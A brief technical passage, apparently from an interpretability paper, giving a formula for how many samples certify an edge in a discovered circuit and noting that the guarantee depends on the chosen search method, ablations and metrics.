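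r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

Here p is the probability that a sample leaves out any given prompt, and τ is the share of samples in which an edge must appear. With both at 0.9, r is 4. The guarantee applies to one search method with fixed settings, so two researchers who choose different ablations or metrics could certify circuits with different edges.
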